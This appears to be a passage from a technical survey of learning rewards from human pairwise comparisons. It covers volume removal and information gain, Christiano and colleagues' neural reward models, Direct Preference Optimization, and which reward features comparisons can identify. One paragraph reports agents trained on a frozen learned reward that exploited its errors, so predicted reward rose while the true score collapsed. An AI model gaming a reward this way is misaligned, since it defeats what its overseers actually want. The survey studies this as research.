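The learner has to infer ε along with the costs, because some people hesitate more than others. If we rescale the three weights to sum to one, the probability of the unsure answer never exceeds one third, even for an exact tie, which seems too low. The poster lists hypotheses for a user study, including that the label on the third button affects people's answers, but reports no results.

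### A reward for driving

Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017), in *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, applied a logistic response model to a driving task in which the learner generates its own questions. Each question shows a traffic situation twice. Another car makes the same moves both times, but the person's car follows trajectory A in one version and trajectory B in the other. The return is a weighted sum of five features, which measure how well the car keeps to the road and to its lane, its speed, its heading and its distance from the other car.

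Sadigh (2017), in *Safe and Interactive Autonomy*, a doctoral thesis with a chapter on the method, uses the two-option formula without β:

P(A | w) = 1 / (1 + exp(−w · φ))

Here w is the list of five weights and φ is the list of features of A minus that of B, so w · φ is the difference in return. The learner proceeds as follows:

1. It starts with a uniform distribution over all weights in a ball of radius one.
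2. It draws a sample of weights from the current distribution.
3. It searches for the situation and pair of trajectories with the best score on that sample.
4. The person answers. If the answer is A, the learner multiplies the density at each w by P(A | w), and otherwise by 1 − P(A | w). It then returns to step 2.

Sadigh justifies the ball by noting that the scale of the weights doesn't affect which trajectory a person prefers. But in the formula, larger weights mean fewer mistakes, so the ball limits how reliable the learner can believe the person to be.

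The score in step 3 is called volume removal. Before rescaling, each answer lowers the density at every w, and the total reduction is the volume that the answer removes. The learner can't know the answer in advance, so it looks for the pair for which the smaller of the two possible reductions is as large as possible:

maximise min{ E[1 − P(A | w)], E[P(A | w)] }

The averages run over the current distribution of weights. The first term is the volume removed if the person answers A, and the second is the volume removed if they answer B.

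The learner picks each question without planning ahead, but Sadigh proves that with ln(1/ε) times as many questions, it removes on average at least 1 − ε times as much volume as the best possible strategy. For ε = 0.05, the factor is 3.0, so 30 questions remove on average at least 95 percent of the volume the best strategy would remove with 10. The proof ignores errors from the sampling in step 2 and assumes that the search in step 3 finds the best pair, which it often won't.

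In simulation, a program with known weights answered the questions. Sadigh measured the average cosine of the angle between the learner's weights and the true ones, which starts at 0 and would be 1 for a perfect match. Volume removal did better than showing the best trajectories for two randomly drawn sets of weights, and better than choosing from a fixed collection of pairs (p < 0.0001 for both). The tests used 2,000 pairs of measurements. If many of these came from successive questions in the same run, as seems likely, they were not independent, and the p-values are too small.

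Generating questions from scratch worked better than using the fixed collection because trajectories are hard to search. This advantage disappeared when the learner could ask about any combination of feature differences, including combinations no car could produce.

Sadigh then asked people ten questions each and had them rate the resulting driving. They preferred trajectories based on their learned weights to trajectories based on altered weights. But most participants ended up with very similar weights, so the study does not show that the method can tailor a car's driving to an individual. Sadigh attributes the similarity to the features and the simulator. Another possible reason is that everyone started from the same reference distribution instead of a uniform one, and ten answers may not have changed it much.

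### Why volume removal can favour identical trajectories

One answer carries at most one bit, and usually much less, so a learner that asks the wrong questions may need several times as many answers. Volume removal, a rule for choosing questions, has a flaw because it gives its highest possible score to a comparison of two identical trajectories. The average of P(A | w) is the learner's predicted probability that the person will answer A, and the rule selects the pair whose two answers are closest to equally likely. If the trajectories are identical, every set of weights predicts a 50 percent chance of each answer, so no other pair can score higher. Sadigh's proof uses the fact that the rule favors equally likely answers, but the thesis doesn't mention this consequence, which Bıyık, Palan and colleagues later proved in *Asking Easy Questions* (2019).

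When the two trajectories in a question are identical, either answer halves the density everywhere and so removes half the volume. Rescaling then restores the original density. A strategy that shows identical trajectories every time removes as much volume as any strategy can, so the convergence bound does not help. Even a guarantee of removing 95 percent of that volume does not ensure that the learner has learned anything about the reward.

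Nearly identical pairs have the same problem. Bıyık and colleagues imagine a robot learning how fast to reach for a plate, with every speed from 0 to 10 metres per second equally likely at first. To split the possibilities in half, it might show one movement at 4.9 metres per second and another at 5.1. A perfect answer would rule out half the possible speeds, but no one could tell the two movements apart.

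### Choosing questions by information gain

Bıyık and colleagues instead choose the question with the highest expected information gain:

information gain = H(answer) − average over w of H(answer | w)

H is the entropy in bits. For two answers, it is 1 when they are equally likely and 0 when one is certain. The first term measures how uncertain the learner is about the answer. The second measures how uncertain the answer would still be if the learner knew the person's weights. A good question is easy for the person to answer but has an answer the learner can't predict. For identical trajectories both terms are 1, so the gain is zero.

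The table below applies the rules to the three equally likely rewards from the earlier example (the original, a free rug and free detours), with β = 1:

| Pair shown | Volume removal, logistic | Volume removal, shortcut | Information gain (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and an exact copy of A | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| B and C | 0.40 | 0.29 | 0.42 |
| A and B | 0.37 | 0.21 | 0.22 |
| A and C | 0.25 | 0 | 0.12 |

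With the logistic formula, volume removal ranks the useless question first but otherwise gives the same ranking as information gain. For B and C, the learner's uncertainty is 0.97 bits and the person's averages 0.55 bits, so the information gain is 0.42 bits.

The shortcut in the third column comes from Sadigh's thesis. To make sampling faster, the algorithm there replaces the logistic function with min(1, exp(w · φ)) when the person answers A, and with min(1, exp(−w · φ)) when they answer B. Only weights that disagree with the answer lose density. A pair of identical trajectories therefore removes no density, so a learner that also used the shortcut to score its questions would avoid such pairs. However, the convergence proof covers only the logistic version.

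Bıyık and colleagues explain the earlier success of volume removal differently. They argue that the search for the best pair usually gets stuck at a local optimum, which happens to be more informative than the global one. In their main simulations, however, they saved time by picking the best of 500,000 randomly generated pairs, so the search could not get stuck in the same way. Volume removal may therefore have been at a disadvantage that it did not have in its original use, though an appendix also reports results without this fixed set of pairs.

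In four simulated tasks, with 100 random true rewards, a learner that chose questions by information gain learned the weights faster than one that used volume removal. It also received fewer wrong answers, especially to the early questions. Random questions led to only slightly more wrong answers than information gain did, so the difficulty of the volume-removal questions accounted for much of the difference.

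The researchers then tested both methods on people, with 15 participants for two simulated tasks and 12 for a real robot arm. Everyone answered 15 questions from each method in random order, without knowing which method had produced them. The measured differences were as follows:

- **Ease.** Participants rated the information-gain questions easier in all three tasks (p < 0.005).
- **Indistinguishable pairs.** Participants less often reported that they couldn't tell the options apart. The difference was significant in the driving task (p < 0.05) and in a task where a robot tosses objects into baskets (p < 0.005), but not for the robot arm.
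- **Final behaviour.** In the two simulated tasks, participants preferred the trajectory based on the information-gain reward (p < 0.05). The researchers did not ask this about the robot arm.

The evidence that the questions were easier is fairly convincing, because people rated every question and the result held in all three tasks. There is weaker evidence that easier questions led to a better reward, since each person made only one judgement in each of two simulated tasks.

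In 2012, Wilson and colleagues had already found a simpler way to avoid indistinguishable pairs. Their learner draws two policies from its current beliefs and looks for a starting state from which they behave very differently. It requires enough difference that, if one of the two policies were the target, the expert would answer correctly about 95 percent of the time. A second, slower method generates many candidate questions and chooses the one expected to change the learner's beliefs most.

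In a task where an underpowered car has to climb a hill, this second method did as well with 50 questions as random selection did with more than 500. Many of the random pairs looked almost the same. However, careful selection hardly helped in two of the four tasks. For a simulated gymnast that swings up into a handstand, 25 random questions were already enough. For a bicycle, the researchers had restricted the starting states to nearly balanced ones, where good and bad riding are easy to tell apart.

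Bıyık and colleagues also let people answer "About Equal". They set the probability of choosing trajectory 1 to 1 / (1 + exp(δ + R₂ − R₁)), where R₁ and R₂ are the returns and δ is the smallest difference the person notices. The formula for trajectory 2 swaps R₁ and R₂, and the remaining probability goes to "About Equal". With δ = 1, "About Equal" has a probability of 46 percent when the returns are equal, so it can be the most likely answer, unlike in the version by Holladay and colleagues. For paths A and B, whose returns differ by one, its probability is 38 percent. In the simulations, the extra option reduced the number of wrong answers for both methods.

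Information gain also provides a rule for when to stop asking. The designer sets a threshold for each question, based for example on the time it takes the person to answer, and the learner stops when no question's expected information exceeds its threshold. The difficulty is deciding how many bits a minute of a person's time is worth. Bıyık and colleagues set the threshold by trying values on simulated users.

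### Starting from demonstrations

All of these learners start with almost no information about the reward, so many of the trajectories they show at first are bad in uninteresting ways. In 2019 Malayandi Palan and three co-authors proposed DemPref to avoid this. A person first gives demonstrations, which the learner uses to form a rough distribution over the weights. It then refines that distribution with comparison questions, generated partly from the demonstrations.

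A demonstration doesn't have to be good for this to work. When a robot arm is hard to steer, a clumsy demonstration can still show which object the person wants to reach and roughly which obstacles to avoid. Comparisons can then show how much extra distance from an obstacle is worth keeping. But if the demonstration is misleading, the learner starts with the wrong beliefs and has to use questions to correct them.

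DemPref used volume removal to select its questions, but Bıyık and colleagues point out that a system that starts from demonstrations can also use information gain, because this method needs only a distribution over the weights and chooses one question at a time.

### Where the response formula came from

The papers before Jeon and colleagues' mostly took the reward from inverse reinforcement learning and the response model from research on preferences. They do not describe deriving the logistic formula by reducing the choice set in the model of demonstrations to two trajectories, although Jeon and colleagues' account makes that origin easy to imagine.

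Wilson and colleagues credit their probit to a 2005 paper on preference learning by Wei Chu and Zoubin Ghahramani. Akrour and colleagues say that researchers usually model noisy preferences with either a normal distribution or the "Luce-Shepard model", which is Luce's ratio rule, also credited to the psychologist Roger Shepard. For the second they cite Luce's 1959 book, a 1957 paper by Shepard and a 2010 paper by Paolo Viappiani and Craig Boutilier on choosing which products to recommend. So by 2013, researchers who trained robots from comparisons already knew the Boltzmann formula as a model of choice, though Akrour and colleagues preferred their own model.

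The 2010 paper is also a reason not to call any of the robotics papers the first to use a logistic response. Holladay and colleagues used one for trajectories a year before Sadigh and colleagues, but recommendation researchers had been asking similar questions about products for years. The formula had been used for pairs since Zermelo.

The origins of the version by Sadigh and colleagues are less clear. In their abstract, they describe the method as building on label ranking, in which a machine learning program learns to order labels by preference. In her thesis, Sadigh explicitly takes the weighted sum of features from inverse reinforcement learning but gives no source for the response formula. Two years later, Bıyık, Sadigh and colleagues attributed the same formula to psychology and neuroscience, citing Luce's book and a textbook on travel demand by Moshe Ben-Akiva and Steven Lerman. They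 based their "About Equal" option on a 1977 paper about choice models in management science.

These citations support the view that the reward came from inverse reinforcement learning and the response formula from Luce and the economists. Someone may still have noticed the connection with demonstrations earlier, since authors often leave out where an idea came from. Anca Dragan co-wrote the 2016 poster, the 2017 driving paper and the 2020 account that joined the two models, so some of these researchers may have known of the connection before anyone published it.

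## Fitting a neural reward function to comparisons of short clips

Sadigh's driving experiment described every trajectory by five features, so the learner only had to find five weights. Such a list is hard to write for a video game in which the agent receives only screen images. Christiano and colleagues therefore replaced the weighted sum with a neural network, a function with thousands of adjustable numbers that takes an observation and an action and returns a reward. The network can learn its own features, but fitting it takes far more answers than fitting five weights. Their method looks for a reward function that fits the answers well, instead of applying Bayes' rule exactly to keep a probability for every candidate.

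### The training loop

Training begins with an agent that acts at random. Clips of its behaviour supply the first comparisons, which make up a quarter of the total in the robot tasks. Three processes then run at the same time:

1. The agent acts, and an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts its policy to increase the reward that the network predicts.
2. The system takes pairs of clips, each one to two seconds long, from the agent's trajectories and shows them to an annotator.
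3. A separate program adjusts the reward network to fit the answers collected so far.

The agent keeps training on the current version of the reward without waiting for answers, and annotators see less than 1 percent of what it does. Questions become less frequent as training goes on, because the reward must be reasonable early but needs only corrections later.

Akrour and colleagues had asked people to compare whole trajectories. Christiano and colleagues used short clips, which their contractors typically compared in three to five seconds, and so collected about a hundred times as many comparisons in less than ten times as much human time. But the two clips usually start from different states, so one may look better only because the agent was already in a good position. Christiano and colleagues told contractors to ignore how the agent had got there and to choose the clip "in which better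 things happen". This amounts to asking them to judge partial return, and researchers disagree about whether people actually judge clips that way.

To choose which pairs of clips to ask about, the system trains three networks on different random samples of the answers. It draws ten times as many pairs as it needs and asks about the ones on which the networks' predictions differ most. It would never choose two identical clips, because all three networks would give them even odds.

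### From answers to rewards

The network's predicted rewards for the steps of a clip add up to a predicted partial return, R̂. The probability that the annotator prefers clip 1 is the logistic function of R̂₁ − R̂₂, as in the two-option formula with β = 1. The program then minimises the cross-entropy loss, summed over all the answers:

loss = −Σ [μ₁ ln P(1 preferred) + μ₂ ln P(2 preferred)]

If the annotator chose clip 1, μ₁ is 1 and μ₂ is 0, and the loss for that answer is minus the logarithm of the probability the model assigned to it. Minimising the total loss maximises the probability of the observed answers, which is how Zermelo rated his players.

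Suppose the predicted returns are 2 and 1, so the model gives clip 1 a probability of 0.731. If the annotator chooses clip 1, the loss is 0.31, and if they choose clip 2, it is 1.31. Each answer changes the gap between the returns in proportion to the probability the model gave the other answer, so choosing clip 2 narrows the gap by almost three times as much as choosing clip 1 widens it.

One answer doesn't show which moment in a clip was good, because the formula uses only the sum of the rewards over each clip. The network has to learn that from many comparisons. If people keep preferring clips in which the agent shoots an enemy ship, whatever else the clips contain, the loss is lowest when the network assigns the reward to the shooting.

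The two remaining buttons need separate treatment:

- **Tie.** μ₁ and μ₂ are both one half, as if the annotator had cast half a vote for each clip. The loss is smallest when the predicted returns are equal, so a tie pulls them together. The model has no separate probability for a tie, unlike the "About Equal" models of Holladay and colleagues and of Bıyık and colleagues.
- **Can't tell.** The system discards the pair. Treating it as a tie would wrongly teach the network that two confusing clips are equally good.

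A network this flexible can also fit noise in the data, and a larger reward gap in favour of the chosen clip always makes that choice more probable under the model. The program therefore holds out about 37 percent of the answers for each network and penalises large weights, adjusting the penalty to keep the loss on the held-out answers between 1.1 and 1.5 times the loss on the training answers. It also rescales the rewards to a fixed average and spread before the agent trains on them, because comparisons don't determine the zero point and reinforcement learning is sensitive to the scale.

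### A constant chance of a random answer

Christiano and colleagues did not use the logistic function alone. They assumed that the annotator answers at random 10 percent of the time, choosing each clip equally often:

P(1 preferred) = 0.9 × logistic(R̂₁ − R̂₂) + 0.05

However large the gap, this probability stays between 0.05 and 0.95. The pure model implies that mistakes all but disappear when one clip is much better than the other. But people also press the wrong key or look away, and they do so about as often when the right answer is obvious. The table shows how the extra term changes the model:

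| Gap in predicted return | Better clip chosen, logistic | Better clip chosen, with random answers | Loss from a wrong answer, logistic | Loss from a wrong answer, with random answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.708 | 1.31 | 1.23 |
| 3 | 0.953 | 0.907 | 3.05 | 2.38 |
| 10 | 0.99995 | 0.950 | 10.00 | 2.99 |

Under the logistic model, one mistake on an obvious pair can outweigh many correct answers. The extra term limits the loss from such a mistake to about 3. It also nearly stops the mistake from changing the reward. When the two returns differ by 10, a wrong answer pulls them together about 1/1,200 as strongly as it would under the logistic model.

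The modified formula is no longer a Bradley–Terry model, and its log-odds are no longer additive. If A beats B and B beats C with probability 0.708 each, Luce's axiom requires A to beat C with probability 0.855, while the formula with random answers gives 0.843. The discrepancy grows with the gaps in reward between clips, because the odds cannot exceed 19 to 1. So the best-known application of the Boltzmann model to trajectories already departed from it, for the plausible reason that people sometimes answer at random. The 10 percent rate of random answers was an assumption, though, and the experiments did not test what happens without it.

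Later work suggests that some protection of this kind is needed. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Alignment via Hypothesis Space Batch Cutting*, cite a finding that PEBBLE, a later method with the same kind of reward model, performed 20 percent worse when 10 percent of the answers were wrong. They drop the Boltzmann formula and go back to cutting the space of rewards. They collect answers in batches, assume that at most a certain share of each batch is wrong, and keep every reward function that disagrees with no more than that share. If the share is 20 percent, a reward function must agree with at least eight answers in a batch of ten. In simulated control tasks, this did about as well as existing methods or better when all the answers were right, and much better when many were wrong. The designer still has to guess the share, and a guess that is too low can eliminate the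 true reward.

### Simulated robots and Atari games

In 2017, Christiano and colleagues tested the method on eight simulated robot tasks and seven Atari games. They hid the true reward from the agent and used it to measure performance. They also removed clues to the reward by blacking out the score on the screen and not telling the agent when an episode had ended. If a robot could tell that falling over ended the episode, it could learn that falling is bad without any feedback.

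"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" compared human contractors with a program that always chose the clip with the higher true reward. Robots trained on 700 of the program's answers did nearly as well as robots trained on the true reward. With 1,400 answers they did slightly better than those robots, perhaps because the learned reward also credits behaviour that usually leads to high reward. The Atari results were more mixed. In BeamRider and Pong, agents trained on 3,300 of the program's answers matched or came close to ordinary reinforcement learning, but in Space Invaders and Breakout they never matched it.

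The contractors answered 700 questions for a robot task and 5,500 for a game. On the robot tasks, their answers were typically between half as efficient as the simulated ones and equally efficient. In most games they worked about as well or slightly worse, and often matched a simulated annotator that gave 40 percent fewer answers. Three tasks stand out:

- **Ant**, a four-legged robot, learned better from people. The instructions asked contractors to prefer clips in which it stood upright, which turned out to be useful guidance. The simulated annotator used the original reward, whose bonus for standing upright helped less.
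- **Enduro**, a racing game, also went better with people, who rewarded any progress towards passing other cars. An agent exploring at random rarely passes one, so even the true reward taught the same algorithm less.
- **Q\*bert** went worse. With human answers the agent never learned to finish the first level, possibly because short clips of this game are hard to follow.

These comparisons are rough because each result with human answers comes from a single training run, while the others are averages of three or five runs. The simulated annotator never made mistakes, so it did not follow the Boltzmann model. The method's success with this annotator shows that it can work even when its model of the annotator is wrong, but provides no evidence that people choose as the formula predicts.

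The researchers also taught behaviours for which no reward existed, making the comparisons themselves. Besides Hopper's backflip, they taught a two-legged robot called Half-Cheetah to run on one leg, using 800 comparisons, and an Enduro agent to stay level with other cars instead of passing them, using 1,300. By their estimate, 5,000 comparisons cost about $36 at the US minimum wage and the computing for one Atari run about $25, so reducing the number of comparisons further would not have saved much.

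### Removing parts of the method

Christiano and colleagues then changed one part of the method at a time, using simulated answers throughout.

Collecting all the comparisons at the start worked badly. The first clips show a clumsy agent, so the network learns only the part of the reward that matters for clumsy behaviour. As the agent improves, it reaches situations that no annotator has judged. In Pong, some agents learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, and played extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of shots.

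On the robot tasks, single frames were much less informative than clips, and matching the results with them would have taken many more comparisons. Longer clips provided more information per question but less per frame. People needed some time to understand even a short clip, and beyond that the time grew with the clip's length. The researchers therefore chose the shortest clips for which the initial time no longer dominated.

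They also trained the network on scores instead of comparisons, using each clip's exact partial return as its score. Comparisons worked much better on the robot tasks, even though exact returns seem to provide more information. This is probably because the size of the rewards varied widely, which makes exact values hard to fit. In the Atari games, where they had reduced each reward to little more than its sign, neither kind of feedback was consistently better. A program supplied both kinds of feedback, so the test doesn't show whether people give more consistent comparisons than scores, which is the main argument for comparisons.

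Choosing questions by how much the three networks disagreed helped less than one might expect, and on some tasks did worse than choosing at random. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, found no improvement over random choice and dropped the method. Three networks may be too few to measure uncertainty well, so these results are weak evidence against the more careful selection rules that researchers use when the reward has only a few weights.

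### Adding demonstrations

An annotator can reward good behaviour only if the agent produces it. In Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game that requires long sequences of correct moves, an agent trained on comparisons alone made no progress. Ibarz and colleagues therefore trained the agent to imitate human demonstrations before improving it with up to 6,800 comparisons. With about 1,000 comparisons, this method beat imitation alone in seven of nine games. Adding demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach a given level of performance.

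In some runs, they also turned the demonstrations into comparisons. The system paired clips of the human player with clips of the agent's first attempts, when it had learned only by imitation, and automatically recorded the human clip as preferred. Comparing each demonstration with a particular clip avoids the partition function over all trajectories. These comparisons helped in Montezuma's Revenge and two other games that are hard to explore, but hurt in Breakout, where the human players had missed the best strategy.

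Human answers were clearly worse than simulated ones in Breakout, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge, and better only in BeamRider. This was partly because annotators tried to encourage exploration by preferring clips in which the agent seemed to be heading somewhere promising. The network learned to reward moving that way, and the agent got stuck repeating fruitless movements. The same kind of guidance had helped in Enduro, so it does not reliably help or hurt.

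The most important experiment trained a new agent on the frozen reward network from a successful run. In three games, the agent's predicted reward kept rising while its actual score collapsed, because it had found behaviour that the network wrongly scored highly. The original agents had avoided this because annotators were still comparing clips during training and could mark such behaviour as bad soon after it appeared. A learned reward is therefore reliable only near the behaviour that people have compared, and training tends to move the agent away from that behaviour.

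### From clips to replies

Christiano and colleagues called their approach preference-based reinforcement learning. According to Kaufmann and colleagues, the name "reinforcement learning from human feedback" came later, with work on language models that often cites the 2017 paper as its origin. For language models, the annotator sees a prompt x and two replies, y₁ and y₂, and the probability of preferring y₁ is the logistic function of r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂). The reward is usually one number for the whole reply instead of a sum over steps. Training then maximises this reward minus a penalty, with weight λ, for moving away from a reference model, usually the language model before this stage of training.

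Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that the separate reward network is unnecessary. The best possible policy for this objective has a known form:

π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / λ) / Z(x)

This is a Boltzmann formula over every possible reply, weighted by the reference model's probabilities, although here it describes the trained model and not a person. Nobody can compute Z(x), the partition function, but the method doesn't need it:

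1. Solving for the reward gives r(x, y) = λ ln(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) + λ ln Z(x).
2. Both replies answer the same prompt, so Z(x) cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other.
3. The logistic function of this difference is the probability of the annotator's choice, now written entirely in terms of the two language models.

The program can therefore adjust the language model itself to minimise the cross-entropy loss. If λ is 0.1 and training has doubled the probability of the preferred reply and halved that of the other, the implied difference in reward is 0.1 × ln 4, or 0.14, and the predicted probability of the annotator's choice is 0.53. Since this is still far below 1, further training continues to raise the probability of the preferred reply relative to the other.

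In a test on summarising forum posts, GPT-4 preferred the method's summaries to human-written ones 61 percent of the time, compared with 57 percent for summaries from the usual reinforcement learning. Human judges also preferred the method's summaries to those from reinforcement learning. The largest models had only 6 billion parameters. The method keeps the Bradley–Terry assumption about annotators, along with any errors in that assumption. It also normally learns from a fixed set of comparisons. Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, report that reinforcement learning does better when those comparisons are not diverse, because it can try out new replies. The Pong agents similarly did worse when all the questions came at the start.

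### Trajectory comparisons in 2025 and 2026

Comparisons of trajectories are still used, mainly in robotics and simulated control. The formula has hardly changed. *PrefO2O* (2026) still adds up predicted rewards over each segment, applies the Bradley–Terry model and minimises the cross-entropy. *RENEW* (2026) applies the same likelihood to a learned simulator of the environment, using people's comparisons to make its predictions more realistic. Most of the recent changes concern who answers the questions and what they are asked.

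Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PrefMoE*, used answers from 100 crowdsourced annotators, who often disagreed. Their reward model mixes the outputs of four smaller ones, in proportions that depend on the clip. On six simulated walking tasks, agents trained on it scored 84.3 on average, against 77.4 for a single model of the same design. The advantage nearly vanished when the answers came from only ten annotators, which suggests that the mixture helps with disagreement. But because the proportions don't depend on the annotator, the model gives one probability for each pair and cannot represent two people who consistently disagree about the same clips.

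Torne and colleagues asked annotators to name the respects in which they were comparing two attempts at a task, such as speed or carefulness, and to choose a winner for each, because it can be unclear which attempt is better overall. For example, a robot moving toast to a plate may use its fingers in one attempt, which is unhygienic, and use the spatula but drop the toast in another. The reward network receives the name of the respect as an extra input, and the usual logistic formula applies to each respect separately. For the toast task, annotators gave 1,477 answers about 295 pairs of full trajectories, using 41 different names.

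On four tasks with a real robot arm, this approach did 38 percentage points better on average than the next best method. The evidence from simulation is more mixed. In a task of sorting objects into containers, it succeeded 84 percent of the time, compared with 79 percent for ordinary comparisons given the same number of answers, a difference within the margin of error. Its advantage was much larger in a task that required combining the speed of some recorded trajectories with the destination of others.

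Other systems use no human annotators. In *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (2026), a model that processes images and text evaluates the attempts of a simulated robot arm. *Robometer* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) generates comparisons by rule from over a million recordings of people and 21 kinds of robot. The rules rank a successful attempt above a failed one, a video of the requested task above a video of another task, and a video played forwards above one that partly runs backwards. Robometer's model learns from these comparisons and also learns to estimate how much of the task is complete. This estimate serves as the reward.

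Adding comparisons improved this estimate. On scenes not in the training data, the rank correlation between the model's scores and the true order of failed, mediocre and successful attempts rose from 0.31 to 0.54, and to 0.64 once the comparisons included failed attempts. Training with this reward for up to 45 minutes raised a real robot's success rate on one task from 20 to 85 percent, compared with 55 percent for another reward model. The difference between the two models could be chance, since each had only 20 trials, but on a two-stage task the success rates were 70 percent with this reward and 20 percent with the other.

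*Robometer* uses a network that processes both videos together and predicts the probability that one wins directly, rather than from the difference between their returns, so the log-odds need not be additive. Because the answers come from fixed rules rather than a person, the logistic function does not model human error and serves only as a convenient way to train a classifier.

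## Which features of the reward comparisons can reveal

Two different reward functions can predict the same answer probabilities for every comparison, in which case no amount of data will show which is the person's. To determine what comparisons cannot reveal about a reward, we assume for now that the Boltzmann model is exactly right and that the learner can request any number of comparisons.

### The zero point and the scale

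Any reward that two clips share cancels out, so comparing equally long clips cannot reveal a constant added to the reward for every step. If both clips have five steps, for instance, a bonus of 2 per step adds 10 to each return.

Comparing clips of unequal length can reveal a constant added to the reward at each step. Suppose that path A across the room takes 11 steps, including its detour step, while path B takes 10 and path C takes 13. A bonus of 2 per step raises the returns of A, B and C from 2, 1 and 0 to 24, 21 and 26, so C goes from worst to best. An annotator comparing whole paths would answer differently under the two rewards, but one comparing five-step clips would not. The constant is harmless if every episode lasts equally long. If the agent can end an episode early, a positive constant encourages it to carry on and a negative one encourages it to finish quickly.

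The scores of individual items are also fixed up to one constant only if a chain of comparisons links every item to every other, according to *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (2026), a review of the statistical theory. If annotators never compare a path in one room with a path in another, each room's scores can shift by a separate constant. A reward function that uses the same features in both rooms can put their scores on the same scale, but only by assuming that a rug cell matters equally in each.

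Comparisons also don't determine the scale of the reward, because halving β and doubling every reward leaves the probability of each answer unchanged. A reliable annotator with mild preferences can therefore answer exactly like an unreliable one with strong preferences. The scale doesn't change which policy is best, but it matters when the reward has to be weighed against something else. In language model training, for example, doubling the reward has the same effect as halving the penalty for moving away from the reference model. The scale also matters when a designer adds up the rewards of several people, since a learner that sets β to 1 for everyone will infer the largest rewards for the most consistent annotators.

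An outside standard can supply the missing zero and unit. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) models each response's quality as normally distributed, with its own mean and spread. Annotators judge whether the response exceeds each of two fixed thresholds. Suppose the thresholds are 0 and 1, and a response passes the lower one 84 percent of the time and the higher one 50 percent of the time. Its quality must then have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1.

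### What unlimited data leaves open

Skalse and colleagues worked out exactly what several kinds of data leave undetermined, taking β as known. Their most favourable result concerns noisy comparisons between clips of any length, which determine the reward of every step that can occur. The argument is short:

1. Compare a clip that consists of a single step, with reward R, to a clip with no steps at all, which has a return of 0.
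2. The probability of preferring the single step is P = exp(βR) / (exp(βR) + 1).
3. Solving for the reward gives R = (1/β) ln(P / (1 − P)).
4. Unlimited answers reveal P exactly, and the same comparison works for every possible step.

Comparing a clip with the same clip plus one extra step would work as well as using an empty clip, which nobody can show an annotator. But the argument needs clips of different lengths, and most systems show clips of equal length. Skalse and colleagues leave restrictions on length to future work. At least some ambiguity returns when lengths are equal, because adding a constant bonus to every step does not change the comparisons.

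Comparisons of complete trajectories leave more room, because they cannot detect what researchers call potential shaping. This gives the agent a credit Φ(s) for being in state s and takes it back when the agent leaves:

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here s′ is the state that the step leads to and γ is the discount factor. Suppose there is no discounting, and the robot gains 5 points when it enters the half of the room near the goal and loses them when it leaves that half or finishes. Every complete path gains 5 and loses 5, so its return is unchanged, but the return of a clip that shows only the crossing rises by 5. Shaping never changes which policy is best, so this ambiguity doesn't matter for an agent that only has to act well.

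| Unlimited data | What remains undetermined |
|---|---|
| Noisy comparisons, clips of any length | Rewards of impossible steps |
| Noisy comparisons, complete trajectories | Shaping with equal credit in all starting states; rewards of unreachable steps |
| Error-free comparisons, clips of any length | At least the scale; in some environments, everything but the order of the step rewards and which are zero; rewards of impossible steps |
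| Noisy demonstrations | Any shaping; how reward is divided among chance outcomes; rewards of unreachable steps |
| Error-free demonstrations | Any change that keeps the same actions best in the states visited |

Demonstrations cannot reveal how reward is divided among chance outcomes, because a demonstrator acts before knowing the result. Suppose a step across a wet floor ends on tiles half the time and on the rug half the time. A reward of 0 for the tiles and −2 for the rug has the same average as −1 for both, so the demonstrator behaves identically under either. Comparisons can distinguish the two rewards because each recording shows where the robot landed. The difference matters if the floor dries and the step ends on tiles 90 percent of the time, because the averages are then −0.2 and −1. Skalse and colleagues prove that a reward inferred from demonstrations may be wrong by any amount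 for actions whose outcomes have changed. This particular problem disappears if the reward depends only on the state and action, as in the networks of Christiano and colleagues.

If the environment stays the same, however, noisy comparisons and all the kinds of demonstrations in the table contain enough information to find an optimal policy. Error-free comparisons of clips sometimes don't, because they show only which clip is better, and an agent facing uncertain outcomes has to know how much better one result is than another.

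### The information in mistakes

When the penalty for a rug cell was either 1 or 5, the learner could tell which from how often a noisy annotator chose the worse path, while an error-free annotator revealed only the order of the paths. Mistakes don't reveal the size of the gap in reward between two clips if their rate is the same at every gap. For example, someone who presses the wrong key on 10 percent of questions, whatever the clips, will pick the better clip 90 percent of the time however large the gap is. Since β is usually unknown, even Boltzmann mistakes reveal only the ratios between gaps, and these ratios depend on the assumed noise curve. If annotators choose one clip 73.1 percent of the time in one pair and 99.9 percent in another, the second gap is 6.9 times as large as the first under the logit but only 5.0 times as large under the probit.

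Error-free answers can sometimes reveal the relative sizes of rewards indirectly. If an annotator finds one rug cell exactly as bad as two detour steps, the penalty for a rug cell must be twice the penalty for a detour step. Skalse and colleagues construct one environment in which a tie like this determines everything about the reward except its scale. In another, only one possible step has a non-zero reward, and any positive value for it fits the answers.

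Estimating a difference in reward from the frequency of mistakes also takes many answers. If an annotator answers the same question n times, independently, the standard error of the estimated difference is roughly 1 / √(nP(1 − P)) when β is 1. With 100 repeats, the standard error is about 0.23 for a true difference of 1 and about 1.2 for a difference of 5. Measuring the difference of 5 as precisely as the difference of 1 would take about 3,000 repeats, because the annotator makes a mistake only about once in 150 answers.

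Even 1.2 is optimistic. At a true difference of 5, all 100 answers agree 51 percent of the time, and the usual estimate, the logarithm of the observed odds, is then infinite. *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (Aiyer and Shao, 2026) keeps the estimate finite by replacing each logarithm of a count k with the sum 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/k. A unanimous result then gives an estimate of 5.2, and the average estimate for a true difference of 5 is 4.6.

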